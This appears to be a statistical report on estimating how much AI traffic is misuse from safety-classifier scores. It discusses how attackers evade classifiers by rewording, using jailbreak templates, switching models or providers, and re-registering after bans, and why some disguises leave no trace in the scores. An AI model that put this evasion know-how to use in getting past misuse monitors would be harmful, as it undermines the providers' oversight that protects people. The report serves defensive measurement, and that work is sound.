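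González and colleagues also moved the boundary between the classes, for example by counting three-star reviews as favourable in training but unfavourable in testing. Every method got worse as the boundary moved further. A company creates the same mismatch in its own estimates when it revises its policy but keeps labels from the old version.

### When the mix within a class changes

The phone-fraud example resembles what González and colleagues call local covariate shift, in which the subtypes of one class change in frequency while the other class stays the same. One of their examples is plankton, whose many species biologists often group into a few broad classes. A class may become more common because just one of its species has multiplied, and the class as a whole then looks different even though each species looks the same as before.

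To imitate this, the researchers used training data in which two thirds of the favourable reviews were for books and one third were for electronics. They then varied the favourable share from 25% to 75% by adding or removing only favourable book reviews. The methods that assume fixed densities did worse than when the share changed but the mix did not. The raw count and the averaged probabilities did better, but by accident. Both tended to overestimate the favourable share when it was low. Most of the remaining favourable reviews were then for electronics, which the classifier missed more often, and these misses cancelled part of the overestimate.

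Misuse has subtypes too. Suppose that the 2,000 harmful requests in the running example are half malware and half fraud, and that 90% of the malware requests and 30% of the fraud requests score above 0.9. The overall true positive rate is 60%, as before. If fraud requests triple, with no change in how they are worded, and malware requests stay the same, there are 4,000 harmful requests, but the true positive rate falls to 45%. The adjusted count still uses 60%, so it gives 0.30% instead of 0.40%, and the company would see a 50% increase when misuse had doubled.

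If the company knew the score densities of malware and fraud requests separately, it could treat them as two classes, and the problem would become an ordinary change in class shares. González and colleagues make the same point about plankton species. The method would need enough labelled requests of each subtype and clear differences between their densities. It would fail for a subtype that nobody had labelled.

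### How benign traffic changes

For a rare class, changes in benign requests distort the estimate more than changes in harmful ones. If the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.9 rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, the classifier flags 2,697 requests in a million instead of 2,198. With the old rate in the formula, the estimate is (0.002697 − 0.001) / (0.60 − 0.001), or 0.28%. The company would report a 40% increase in misuse even though the harmful requests had not changed. The calibrated average would be 0.23%, which is also too high but closer to the true 0.20%.

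An ordinary product launch could cause a rise of this size. If the new product accounts for 5% of benign traffic and 1.1% of its requests are false positives, the overall rate goes from 0.10% to 0.15%. A coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks in many steps, could have this effect if its requests contain error logs and security code that look like preparations for an attack. A launch in a country whose language was rare in the classifier's training data could too. A change in format can also affect scores. González and colleagues mention Twitter's decision in 2017 to double the maximum length of a tweet, which changed the text of both favourable and unfavourable opinions.

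Growth in benign traffic can also hide misuse. Suppose the company launches a customer-service assistant that brings in another million requests, all benign and none scoring above 0.9. The same 2,000 harmful requests are now part of two million, so the true prevalence falls to 0.10%. The flagged share falls to 0.11%, and the adjusted count with the old false positive rate is about 0.017%, or about 330 harmful requests instead of 2,000.

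The company can avoid this error by making a separate estimate for each product and adding up the results. Tasche discusses the assumption behind this approach, called sparse joint shift. The class densities have to stay fixed only among items that share certain features, such as the product or language, while the mix of those features can change freely. However, each group needs its own reference data. If the company divided 10,000 benign labels equally among ten products, it would expect only about one false positive per product at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

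Checking for drift also requires a large sample. A random sample of 1,000 recent requests can show whether the bulk of the benign density has moved, but not whether its highest scores have become slightly more common. With 10,000 benign requests from the old period and 10,000 from the new one, a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% in the share with the highest scores is about equal to the standard error of the difference. The company would often miss this rise, even though it changes the estimate by two fifths.

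### Reference data that never matched the traffic

All of this assumes that the harmful density was right at the start. Because real harmful requests are rare, a company may take its harmful examples from a red team (people it asks to imitate attackers) or from another language model. The density then stays fixed only if real attackers' requests have the same distribution of scores as these imitations, and there is little reason to expect that.

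The error can go in either direction. Red-teamers who write one blunt request for each line of the policy will produce examples that are easier to recognise than real misuse. If 90% of their requests score above 0.9, but only 60% of real harmful requests do, the company will estimate a prevalence of 0.13% instead of 0.20%. Red-teamers rewarded for getting past the classifier will produce examples that are harder to recognise than most real misuse. If only 30% of their requests score above 0.9, the estimate will be 0.40%.

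Comparisons over time are less affected. As long as the benign density is right and the density of real harmful requests does not change, an adjusted count at a single threshold is wrong by the same factor every month. The company could still see that misuse had doubled, even if it did not know the actual level.

Taking harmful examples from real traffic removes the imitation problem but can introduce another. Reviewers find harmful requests fastest among those with high scores, but Wu and Resnick warn against reading the class densities directly from a sample chosen by score. Suppose reviewers in the running example label 1,000 requests from each of the four bins. They will find about 604 harmful requests, and 546 of them, or 90%, will score above 0.9, compared with 60% of harmful requests in traffic. The benign density will be even further off, because 13% of the benign requests in the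 sample will score above 0.9, compared with 0.1% in traffic.

The company can correct this by weighting each labelled request by the number of requests in traffic that it represents. A request from the highest bin then counts as 2.2 requests and one from the lowest as 948, which restores both densities on average. The estimate for the lowest bin is still unreliable, because the bin contains only 100 of the 2,000 harmful requests in traffic and a sample of 1,000 from it will usually contain none. If the sample does contain one, that request counts as 948 and raises the estimated number of harmful requests by almost half.

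## How attackers who adapt change the harmful density

Even well-weighted reference data describe harmful requests only as they were when the company collected them. Since then, the people who send such requests may have noticed that the company blocks some requests and bans some accounts. Adaptation is any change they make in response. It depends on the classifier, unlike a change in topics or languages, and it usually makes harmful requests harder to recognise. The mixture method then underestimates the prevalence, and its estimate can fall while misuse is rising.

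### The bias when the true positive rate changes

Let T be the true positive rate in the reference data, T′ the rate in current traffic, and F the false positive rate, which stays the same. The flagged share of current traffic is θT′ + (1 − θ)F. The company doesn't know T′, so it corrects this share with the old T:

estimate = [θT′ + (1 − θ)F − F] / (T − F) = θ(T′ − F) / (T − F).

The estimate is therefore the true prevalence multiplied by (T′ − F) / (T − F). If the true positive rate falls by half, the estimate is about half the true prevalence. If harmful requests become less likely than benign ones to score above the threshold, the estimate is negative no matter how much misuse there is.

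Adaptation by harmful users only scales the estimated share of harmful requests. The estimate may then be too low or too high, but adaptation can't make it positive when there is no misuse, whereas an error in the false positive rate can.

Measuring T more carefully does not help. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which estimates both error rates by cross-validation. The company splits its labelled data into parts and, for each part, tests a classifier trained on the others. Because all of those data are old, the procedure gives a good estimate of T but no information about T′.

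In the running example, suppose harmful requests double from 2,000 to 4,000 per million and their score density changes at the same time.

| Score | Old h | New h | Harmful requests before | Harmful requests after | All requests before | All requests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 100 | 1,600 | 948,200 | 947,800 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200 | 1,200 | 40,120 | 41,040 |
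| 0.5–0.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 500 | 800 | 9,482 | 9,764 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1,200 | 400 | 2,198 | 1,396 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the adjusted count is (0.001396 − 0.001) / 0.599, or 0.066%. The true prevalence has doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, but the company's estimate has fallen by two thirds. Maximum likelihood gives 0.073%, which is hardly any better, because it relies mostly on the highest bin. Assuming a fixed calibration curve instead of fixed densities gives 0.16%, also below the original 0.2%.

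The company's interval would not reveal the error. If the company had measured the old densities perfectly, a million requests would give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.08%, far below the true 0.4%. Lower thresholds give closer estimates because more of the harmful requests still score above them, but the estimates at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.25 are only 0.14% and 0.24%.

The change in this example is large, but a smaller one would also reverse the apparent trend. At a threshold of 0.9, misuse that doubles appears to decline if the true positive rate drops from 60% to below about 30%.

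### Rewording, bans, departures and retries

The most obvious way for attackers to adapt is to reword their requests. Their aim stays the same, so there are as many harmful requests as before, but those requests get lower scores. If the prevalence in the example had stayed at 0.2% and only the density had changed, the adjusted count would have dropped to 0.03%. A company that had just introduced a safeguard might conclude that the safeguard had prevented five sixths of the misuse, even though it had prevented none.

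Bans can lower the average score of harmful requests even if nobody rewords anything, because they remove the people whose requests score high. Suppose each harmful user's requests always fall in the same score bin, and the company bans the senders of three quarters of the harmful requests that score above 0.9. Of the original 2,000 harmful requests, 1,100 remain, and only 300 (27%) score above 0.9. The true prevalence has fallen by 45%, to 0.11%, but the adjusted count has fallen by 75%, to 0.05%, so the company would greatly overestimate how much the bans reduced misuse.

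This effect can level off. If new harmful users keep arriving and enforcement stays the same, the mix of harmful users stabilizes, with inconspicuous ones over-represented because they last longer. Suppose equal numbers of conspicuous and inconspicuous harmful users arrive each day, and the company bans the conspicuous ones after one day and the inconspicuous ones after ten. About 91% of the harmful users active at any time are then inconspicuous. Reference data from this period would give the right harmful density only until the company changed how quickly it banned users.

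People can also move their harmful requests to another provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude. Its customers disliked that Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked their requests, so the developer routed sensitive biology questions to another company's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using newly registered identities.

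When attackers leave a company, the true prevalence of misuse there falls, but the density of the remaining harmful requests also changes, as it does after bans. Attackers can also switch models within one company. In another of Anthropic's cases, a bird flu researcher used only the company's weakest class of models because Anthropic's classifiers block such work on stronger models. A company that estimated prevalence only for its strongest models could mistake such a switch for a decline in misuse. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says that they "aren't typical misuse", so they show that people respond in these ways but not how often.

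Blocking can also increase the number of harmful requests, because blocked senders may try again. Suppose the company blocks the 1,200 harmful requests that score above 0.9, and each sender makes one more attempt, which scores below 0.9. There are now 3,200 harmful requests, and the true prevalence is 0.32%. The number scoring above 0.9 is still 1,200, so the adjusted count stays at 0.20%.

If the second attempts had the same score distribution as the original requests, h would stay fixed and the adjusted count would correctly give 0.32%. The harmful share of requests would then have risen by 60%, even though the number of people with a harmful aim had not changed.

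### When a disguise raises the score

Adaptation does not always lower scores, because a disguise can itself look suspicious. Some people put their request inside a jailbreak template, a standard text meant to stop a model from refusing. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tests detectors on such templates using BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 in jailbreak form.

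One specialised detector, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the harmful questions in jailbreak form but at most 3.3% of the plainly worded ones in any of eleven harm categories. (The paper's summary table appears to have the column headings for these two kinds of question swapped, since the paper's results by category match only this reading.) In a blog post about the work, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers wrote that specialised detectors flag every question in a jailbreak template, "even if you ask for the recipe for hot chocolate".

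*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger benchmark of 33 systems, shows that "every" is a modest exaggeration. On harmless requests in jailbreak form, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose language models. Lakera Guard, the detector that caught the most jailbreaks, detected 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. On plainly worded requests, several leading systems had false positive rates below 1%. The medians for jailbreaks are rough, because only five specialised detectors were tested on them and one of the four data sets used a single harmless request in hundreds of disguises.

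If harmful users started using templates that such a classifier recognises, the share of their requests scoring above 0.9 might rise from 60% to 90%. The company would then estimate a prevalence of 0.30% when the true value was 0.20%. Harmless users who copied the templates would add another error. If 1,000 benign requests in a million used the templates and half of those scored above 0.9, this error would be as large as the one caused by the product launch described earlier.

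Other disguises make harmful requests harder to detect. For the hardest of the thirteen types that Waibl and colleagues used in their own data set, the median system detected only 11.6% of requests. The true positive rate could therefore rise or fall sharply if attackers switched disguises.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) suggests which classifiers are less vulnerable to attackers who adapt. When people adapt, they change how an outcome relates to features that merely tend to accompany it, but features that cause the outcome remain informative. A request is harmful because of what it asks for, and usually not because of its form. The harmful density should therefore be steadier for a classifier that responds to content than for one that responds to form.

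### Adversarial classification

Spam filtering was an early reason for computer scientists to model a classifier's opponent. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats email as a mixture of innocent and malicious messages, just as the mixture method treats AI traffic. In its model, the adversary can edit only malicious messages. It edits one only if the filter would otherwise catch it and the adversary would gain more from getting it through than it would lose by editing it. The class shares and the density of innocent messages stay the same, so the fixed-density assumption fails only for h, the harmful density.

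They tested the model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. At first, the filter missed 94 spam messages and flagged two legitimate ones. A simulated spammer then added up to 20 harmless words to each spam message, and the filter missed all 481 while still flagging two legitimate messages. An adjusted count based on the old error rates would put the share of spam at −0.02%, when it was actually 16.6%. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408 spam messages, and the adjusted count would be about 3%.

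The researchers also built a filter that anticipates the added words. It missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones, so a developer can repair a classifier after an attack. The repair does not make h stable, because the spammer can respond to the new filter. In a longer simulation where both sides kept responding, their strategies never settled. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they soon looked innocent again. A reference sample from any one round would have been wrong for the next round.

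These simulations are close to a worst case, because the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works and always finds the easiest edits. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, uses the same kind of mixture but assumes that each change makes a bad item less profitable. For example, a heavily disguised advertisement attracts fewer buyers. If an unaltered item that gets through is worth 1, attackers who changed nothing gained 0.19 per item on average. They could raise this to 0.50 if changes carried no penalty. With the smaller of the two penalties in the simulations, the best change the researchers found raised it only to 0.20, so attackers had almost no reason to change anything and h would stay nearly fixed.

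The researchers also proved that once the two sides reach an equilibrium, neither has a reason to change what it does. The harmful density could then be stable even if it differed from the original, so a company could measure it again and rely on the new measurement. However, their simulations were simple, with items described by six numbers drawn from bell curves, and their search may have missed better changes.

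Much therefore depends on how hard it is to change a harmful request. Editing text is easy, but some edits defeat the purpose. A spammer who removes the link to a malicious website gains nothing from the message. AI may also be reducing the work needed to try many versions. Anthropic describes an espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. That group was avoiding antivirus software, not a misuse classifier, but AI could save the same labour in both cases.

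### Strategic classification and performative prediction

People who are not attackers also respond to classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of parents who buy an attic full of unread books because a school uses the number of books at home to predict success. In its model, people know the classifier and change their input only if it would otherwise reject them and the benefit of acceptance exceeds the effort or expense of the change.

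If a classifier blocks requests scoring above 0.9, this theory predicts that h will change only around that threshold. Harmful requests slightly above 0.9 move to just below it, while those far above stay where they are because changing them enough would take too much effort. If half of the harmful requests in the highest bin moved just below 0.9, an adjusted count at that threshold would fall from 0.20% to 0.10%. An adjusted count at 0.5 would still correctly give 0.20%, because the requests that moved would still score above 0.5. A company could therefore protect its estimate from this shift by measuring at a threshold well below the one it uses for blocking, but in the running example this would roughly double the random error from the false positive rate.

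Real people respond less exactly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that perfect responses would leave a gap on one side of the threshold, a gap that real data often lack. American credit scores from 2003 showed no break at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs, but this was because teachers adjusted their students' marks, and the jump disappeared after grading reforms.

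Jagadeesan and colleagues propose instead that each person responds to a slightly mistaken idea of the classifier. Harmful requests would then spread over a range of lower scores instead of piling up just below the blocking threshold. Some would also score below 0.5, so measuring at a lower threshold would give only partial protection.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues treat the distribution of the data as a function of the deployed model, without modeling people's motives. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), this approach differs from the others mainly in assuming smoothness, meaning that a small change in the deployed model can cause only a small change in the data. In this framework, each classifier and each way of using it has its own harmful density.

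The theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution both times. This may not hold for AI misuse because attackers learn, so harmful requests in a classifier's sixth month may look different from those in its first week. Reference data collected under the current classifier could therefore become invalid even if the company changes neither the classifier nor its enforcement.

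Smoothness can also limit the error in an estimate based on average scores. Perdomo and colleagues measure change by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is 0.1 for the scores of harmful requests, their average score can fall by at most 0.1. With the earlier averages of 0.8 for harmful requests and 0.03 for benign ones, the estimate would be too low by at most 0.1/0.77, or 13% of the true share. An estimate based on a threshold has no such limit, because a tiny fall in score can move a request below the threshold. The limit is useful only if the company has some idea of how far the scores have moved.

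### What happened to spam

Spam's share of email is a real-world example of a harmful density that changes over time. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett combined an archive of spam from 2002 with his own legitimate messages and estimated that spam's share of weekly email ranged from about 67% to 99% over the year. In another person's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. The content of the archived spam also changed.

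Fawcett distinguishes two reasons why the content changed. One is that new products and scams came and went. For example, a test of weekly word counts found a burst of terms from a Nigerian money-transfer scam in week 18, and the word "christmas" became common late in the year. These changes would have happened without any filters.

The other reason is what Fawcett calls an arms race. Early spam had predictable subject lines, which mail programs began to filter. When filters began to scan the body of messages too, spammers disguised words. Some filters then removed the disguises and counted them as further evidence of spam, so adaptation raised scores here as well. Fawcett expected spammers to eventually evade any new filter.

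This is good evidence that a company can't measure a harmful density once and use it for years. It is weaker evidence about how quickly adaptation changes the density, because the word counts cover only one year and Fawcett reports no filter scores. Part of the density also seems to last, since words such as "free" and "click" kept coming back.

Signals that are hard for attackers to change may stay useful for longer. Kantarcioglu and colleagues write that checking senders' network addresses helped reduce the proportion of spam in 2005, when experts still disagreed about content-based filters. A misuse classifier that used account information as well as text might therefore have a steadier harmful density, although attackers can replace accounts too, as the operator who returned to Claude under new identities did.

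### How the error grows with the share of users who adapt

The comparison with spam may overstate the problem for AI traffic. Spammers send messages in bulk for money, so they have good reason to study which messages get through. Someone who asks an AI model a harmful question once, out of anger or curiosity, may give up after a refusal and never learn how the classifier scored the request. If most harmful requests come from such people, h could stay nearly fixed even though a minority adapts.

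A simple model treats harmful requests as a blend. Let α be the share that comes from users who have adapted since the company collected its reference data, and let A be the true positive rate for those requests. The remaining requests keep the old rate T, so

T′ = (1 − α)T + αA,

and the bias formula becomes

estimate = θ[1 − α(T − A) / (T − F)].

The relative error grows in proportion to α. The table uses a threshold of 0.9, a true prevalence of 0.4%, and the new density from the earlier example for the adapting users, so A is 10%.

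| Share of harmful requests from users who adapt | Overall true positive rate | Adjusted count (true value 0.40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.37% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 35% | 0.23% |
| 75% | 22.5% | 0.15% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.07% |

If a tenth of the harmful requests come from users who adapt, the estimate is 8% too low, which is less than the random error in many of the earlier examples. If prevalence had doubled from 0.2%, the company's estimate would still nearly double. If about 60% of the harmful requests came from users who adapt, the estimate would stay at 0.20% and the company would miss the doubling.

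Each request from a user who adapts adds only about a sixth of a request to the estimate, so growth among these users is the hardest kind to see. Suppose harmful requests from ordinary users stay at 2,000, and another 2,000 arrive from users who adapt. Misuse has doubled, but the adjusted count rises by only 17%.

The share in this formula is a share of requests, which can be much larger than the share of users. If 5% of harmful users adapt and each sends 20 times as many requests as a harmful user who doesn't, they send just over half of all harmful requests. Persistent and organised users are likely to send more requests and to have more reason to adapt.

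Intermediaries make the distinction between adapting and non-adapting users less clear. The platform that redirected biology questions served dozens of researchers, and its developer made the change for all of them, so they didn't have to adapt themselves. A reseller could turn thousands of occasional users into adapting users with a single update.

A very large operation can also dominate the harmful density without adapting. Anthropic describes an app studio that used Claude to produce about 2.36 million messages from fake dating profiles in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. Such requests would probably score much like benign ones from the start. If the reference data did not include them, one new customer like this could greatly increase the true prevalence while hardly changing the estimate.

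Assuming a fixed density is therefore most reasonable over short periods when enforcement doesn't change, and for harmful requests that come mostly from many unconnected people. The assumption is weak for organised misuse. The density may also never settle. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that if some people respond perfectly to the classifier and others don't respond at all, there may be no classifier that remains the best one for the behaviour it causes, so a company that kept retraining might never reach a stable point. Their model with imperfect responses avoids this problem.

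### Using scores only for measurement

A company could try to remove the incentive to adapt by using two classifiers, one to block requests and trigger bans and the other only to estimate prevalence. If nobody acts on the second classifier's scores, an attacker gains nothing by lowering them. Theory gives some support for this. In Hardt and colleagues' model, nobody changes an input unless the change turns a rejection into an acceptance. Perdomo and colleagues focus on predictions that support decisions, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) likewise describes how actions based on predictions can change the environment.

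But attackers would still adapt to the blocking classifier and to the model's own refusals, and the measurement classifier would score the same altered text. If the two classifiers had learned from similar examples, a change that lowered one score would often lower the other. Bans would also still remove the most conspicuous users. And the company presumably wants the estimate so that it can act on it. If the measurement classifier showed that fraud was rising and the company tightened its rules on fraud, attackers would have a reason to adapt again.

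Hardt and colleagues call keeping a classifier secret "not a robust solution", because details can leak and outsiders can often work out how the classifier behaves from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that people who don't know the classifier will still try to improve their outcome. A classifier used only for measurement has one advantage here, since it makes no visible decisions for anyone to learn from.

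*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested detectors for prompts about biological weapons. The detectors reuse the main model's computations, so they need little extra computation. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 from red-teamers who had been attacking other classifiers and knew nothing about these detectors. The best detector slightly outperformed a separate classifier that needs about a quarter as much computation as the main model. Detectors can therefore be useful even against attacks aimed at a different system.

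The study compares detectors with each other rather than disguised prompts with plain ones, so it does not show how far such attacks lower the true positive rate. Its red-team prompts were also limited to those that drew a harmful response from the main model, whereas traffic includes failed attempts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the detectors that need the least compute could do relatively worse under direct attack. Independent evidence is even scarcer, because Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the monitoring systems that large AI companies use internally.

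If a company uses a good classifier only for measurement, every harmful request that only this classifier recognises goes through. The company can avoid some of this harm by scoring old traffic with a new classifier before using it to block anything. People who sent requests in March cannot have adapted to a classifier built in June, although they may have adapted to the one in use then. The company would still need labelled harmful requests from March to measure the new classifier's harmful density for that month.

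## What can be concluded when the harmful density is unknown

A company may have millions of recent scores but no labelled harmful requests from the current period. In the adaptation example, misuse doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% of requests, but harmful requests also began to score lower, so the adjusted count fell to 0.066%. The company can sometimes tell from the scores that such an estimate is wrong. If it knows the benign density, it can also use the scores to set a minimum for the prevalence, but it can't set a maximum without assuming something about the harmful density.

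### Testing the fit

In the adaptation example, the adjusted counts at thresholds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25 are 0.066%, 0.138% and 0.244%. This disagreement suggests that a reference density is wrong. A chi-squared test measures how badly the old densities fit. For each bin, the company squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected from the best-fitting mixture, then divides by the expected count. The table shows the result for a million requests.

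| Score | Expected count | Actual count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 949,339 | 947,800 | 2.5 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 40,044 | 41,040 | 24.8 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 9,177 | 9,764 | 37.5 |
| 0.9–1 | 1,440 | 1,396 | 1.4 |

The total is about 66. Four bins and one fitted weight leave 2 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would produce a total above 6 only one time in 20. Nearly all the misfit comes from the two middle bins, which hold more requests than any mixture of the old densities can explain.

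This calculation treats the reference densities as exact. If the company had measured b on 10,000 benign requests, the random error in b would be about ten times that in the traffic, and a test that accounted for the error in b would rarely detect the change. The company would need about 240,000 benign reference requests to detect the change nine times out of ten.

Vaz and colleagues give a test that allows for errors in the reference data. It finds the mixture of the two reference distributions that is closest to the traffic and measures the gap between them. It then simulates new reference data and new traffic many times from that mixture, to see how often chance alone leaves a gap as large.

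*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) suggests a two-sample test, which checks whether the labelled data, reweighted to the estimated class shares, look like the new data. A company that applied this test to the text of requests could notice a new way of disguising harmful requests that left the scores unchanged. But ordinary changes in topic would also make the test fail.

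### Benign changes that look like adaptation

A poor fit shows that something has changed, but not what. The counts in the table could also come from traffic in which nobody had adapted. They would be the same if there were only 500 harmful requests, scoring as they did in the reference data, and the benign shares in the four bins had moved from 95%, 4%, 0.9% and 0.1% to about 94.8%, 4.1%, 0.96% and 0.11%. The prevalence would then be 0.05% instead of 0.4%. A new product could easily cause a change of that size in the benign shares.

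The company would have to respond very differently in these two cases. In one, attackers are getting past its classifier. In the other, misuse has fallen by three quarters from the original 0.2%, and the company only needs new benign reference data.

### Comparing two classifiers

A second classifier can provide evidence not available from the first one's scores. If both classifiers' score densities have stayed fixed, their estimates can differ only by chance.

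Suppose the company blocks requests with one classifier and also runs another, and both originally had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Attackers adapt to the first, which lowers its true positive rate to 10% and the second's to 40%. If the true prevalence is 0.4%, estimates based on the original rates are 0.07% from the first classifier and 0.27% from the second. The difference shows that at least one classifier's densities have changed. If the company is sure of both false positive rates and believes that adaptation has only lowered scores, it should trust the higher estimate more, though it is still too low.

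If both true positive rates had dropped to 10%, as could happen with classifiers trained on similar examples, both estimates would have been 0.07%. Agreement between classifiers is therefore useful evidence only if they tend to miss different requests.

The company can learn more by sorting requests into bins by both scores together. A disguise that works only against the first classifier produces requests with a low first score and a high second score. If that combination is rare among benign requests, even a modest number of disguised ones will be detectable. To avoid detection, harmful requests would need to match benign ones on the combination of scores, which is harder than matching them on each score separately.

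### Why no test can catch every adaptation

Some adaptations leave no trace in the scores. Suppose a share a of harmful requests keeps the old density h, while the rest, 1 − a, come to score exactly like benign requests. The new harmful density is ah + (1 − a)b, so the traffic becomes

f = θ[ah + (1 − a)b] + (1 − θ)b = aθh + (1 − aθ)b.

This is a mixture of the two old densities, with aθ in place of θ. It fits the scores perfectly, and every method that assumes fixed densities estimates the prevalence as aθ. If misuse doubled to 0.4% and half of the harmful requests were disguised in this way, the company would see the same distribution of scores as when the prevalence was 0.2%.

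The distribution of the scores depends on a and θ only through their product aθ, which is the same in both situations. Any test applied to the scores therefore raises an alarm equally often in both, however much traffic is logged. A second score would help only if its distribution differed between disguised and benign requests.

Attackers can achieve this without knowing the benign density. Requests that resemble ordinary ones, such as the fake dating profiles written as role-play, are enough.

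Vaz and colleagues describe how their test can fail when the scores of the negative class change. In one of their simulations, 60% of the new items are positive, and the negatives can drift until they score exactly like positives. A mixture of 100% positives then fits perfectly, so the test has no power to detect the resulting 40-percentage-point error.

If the company assumes only that the ratio h/b has stayed the same at every score, a good fit is no evidence that the estimate is accurate. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, proved that when maximum likelihood gives an estimate strictly between 0 and 1, some pair of densities with the old ratio fits the data exactly. In the adaptation example, benign shares of 94.8%, 4.1%, 0.96% and 0.10% and harmful shares of 5.0%, 10.2%, 26.6% and 58.2% keep the old ratio and reproduce the traffic with a prevalence of 0.073%.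 The chi-squared test would then no longer show a poor fit, but the estimate would be no closer to the true 0.4%.

### A lower bound that needs only the benign density

The company can drop h altogether if it accepts a minimum instead of an estimate. The mixture equation can be written as

θh = f − (1 − θ)b.

The left side cannot be negative, so f must be at least (1 − θ)b in every bin. Dividing by b and rearranging gives

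θ ≥ 1 − f/b.

This holds in every bin, so the bin with the smallest ratio f/b gives the strongest bound. In the adaptation example, that is the lowest bin, where the ratio is 0.9478/0.95, so the harmful share is at least 0.23%. Of the million requests, 947,800 score below 0.25. These include 95% of the benign requests, so at most 947,800/0.95, or about 997,684, requests are benign, and at least 2,316 are harmful.

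The true prevalence is 0.4%, so the bound misses almost half of the misuse. The bound is still more useful than the adjusted count of 0.066%, because it shows that misuse is above the earlier level of 0.2%.

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) derives the same bound for any classifier with a threshold. The bound equals the adjusted count with the true positive rate set to 100%. If the rate were lower, the classifier would have missed some harmful requests, so the prevalence would be higher.

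The company can also subtract the largest possible benign part from the traffic and look at what remains. Here, 2,316 requests remain, with 0%, 49%, 34% and 17% of them in the four bins. Only 17% score above 0.9, compared with 60% in the old harmful density. If b is right, this suggests that harmful requests now score lower. However, the leftover shares are not the true new density, because the subtraction also removed harmful requests that resemble benign ones.

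### How errors in the benign density affect the bound

The bound needs a very accurate b. The table shows the results for the same traffic with three versions of the benign density.

| Benign shares in the four bins | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 95%, 4%, 0.9%, 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 94.8%, 4.1%, 0.97%, 0.13% | 0.02% |
| 94.8%, 4.2%, 0.9%, 0.1% | 2.3% |

In the second row, the share in the lowest bin is 0.2 points smaller than in the first, and the bound falls almost to zero. With 10,000 benign reference requests, an error of that size is less than one standard error. In the third row, the same 0.2 points have all moved to the second bin, which now appears to hold too little traffic. If the first row is the true density, a company that used the third would report a "minimum" almost six times the true prevalence. Taking the smallest ratio over many bins makes this mistake more likely, because it tends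 to select the bin where error has lowered the ratio most.

Blanchard and colleagues correct for this by adding a margin of error to the traffic's share and subtracting another from the benign share before dividing. Their general margin is wide because it covers a whole family of thresholds at once. For 100,000 requests and 95% confidence, it is about 3.7 percentage points even for a single score, which is far too wide for a class that makes up 0.4% of traffic.

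The company can do better by choosing one threshold in advance and using an ordinary standard error. At a threshold of 0.25, the 95% lower limit in the adaptation example would typically be about 0.11% with 100,000 benign reference requests and zero with 10,000.

Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, give a lower confidence limit that uses the whole distribution of scores and needs no tuning, but they assume that b is known exactly. This is reasonable in their main application, a study that tests thousands of genes, because theory gives the distribution of test results for unaffected genes. *Extending the Patra-Sen Approach to Estimating the Background Component* (2021) also describes a completely known background as a natural choice in many practical situations. No theory gives the distribution of a misuse classifier's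 scores on benign requests, so a company has to measure b and accept the error in that measurement.

Estimates can be poor even when b is known. Patra and Sen compared ten estimators in simulations with 5,000 observations and a true share of 1%, and the average estimates ranged from about 0% to 3.6%. Patra and Sen's lower confidence limits were more dependable. In separate simulations with true shares from 0% to 10%, the nominal 95% limits were at or below the true share in 95–99% of samples.

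### When the bound equals the truth

Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation. They have one sample from a mixture and another from one of its components, and they want to estimate the weight of that component. Without further assumptions, many weights are consistent with the samples. It is even possible that every request is harmful and h is the density of all traffic.

Most methods avoid this problem by assuming irreducibility. The harmful density is irreducible with respect to the benign one if it cannot be written as a mixture that includes the benign density. With binned scores, this means at least one bin receives benign requests but no harmful ones. Blanchard and colleagues call such a density a "proper novelty distribution".

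Patra and Sen show how far the bound is from the truth when the condition fails:

lower bound = θ × (1 − smallest value of h/b).

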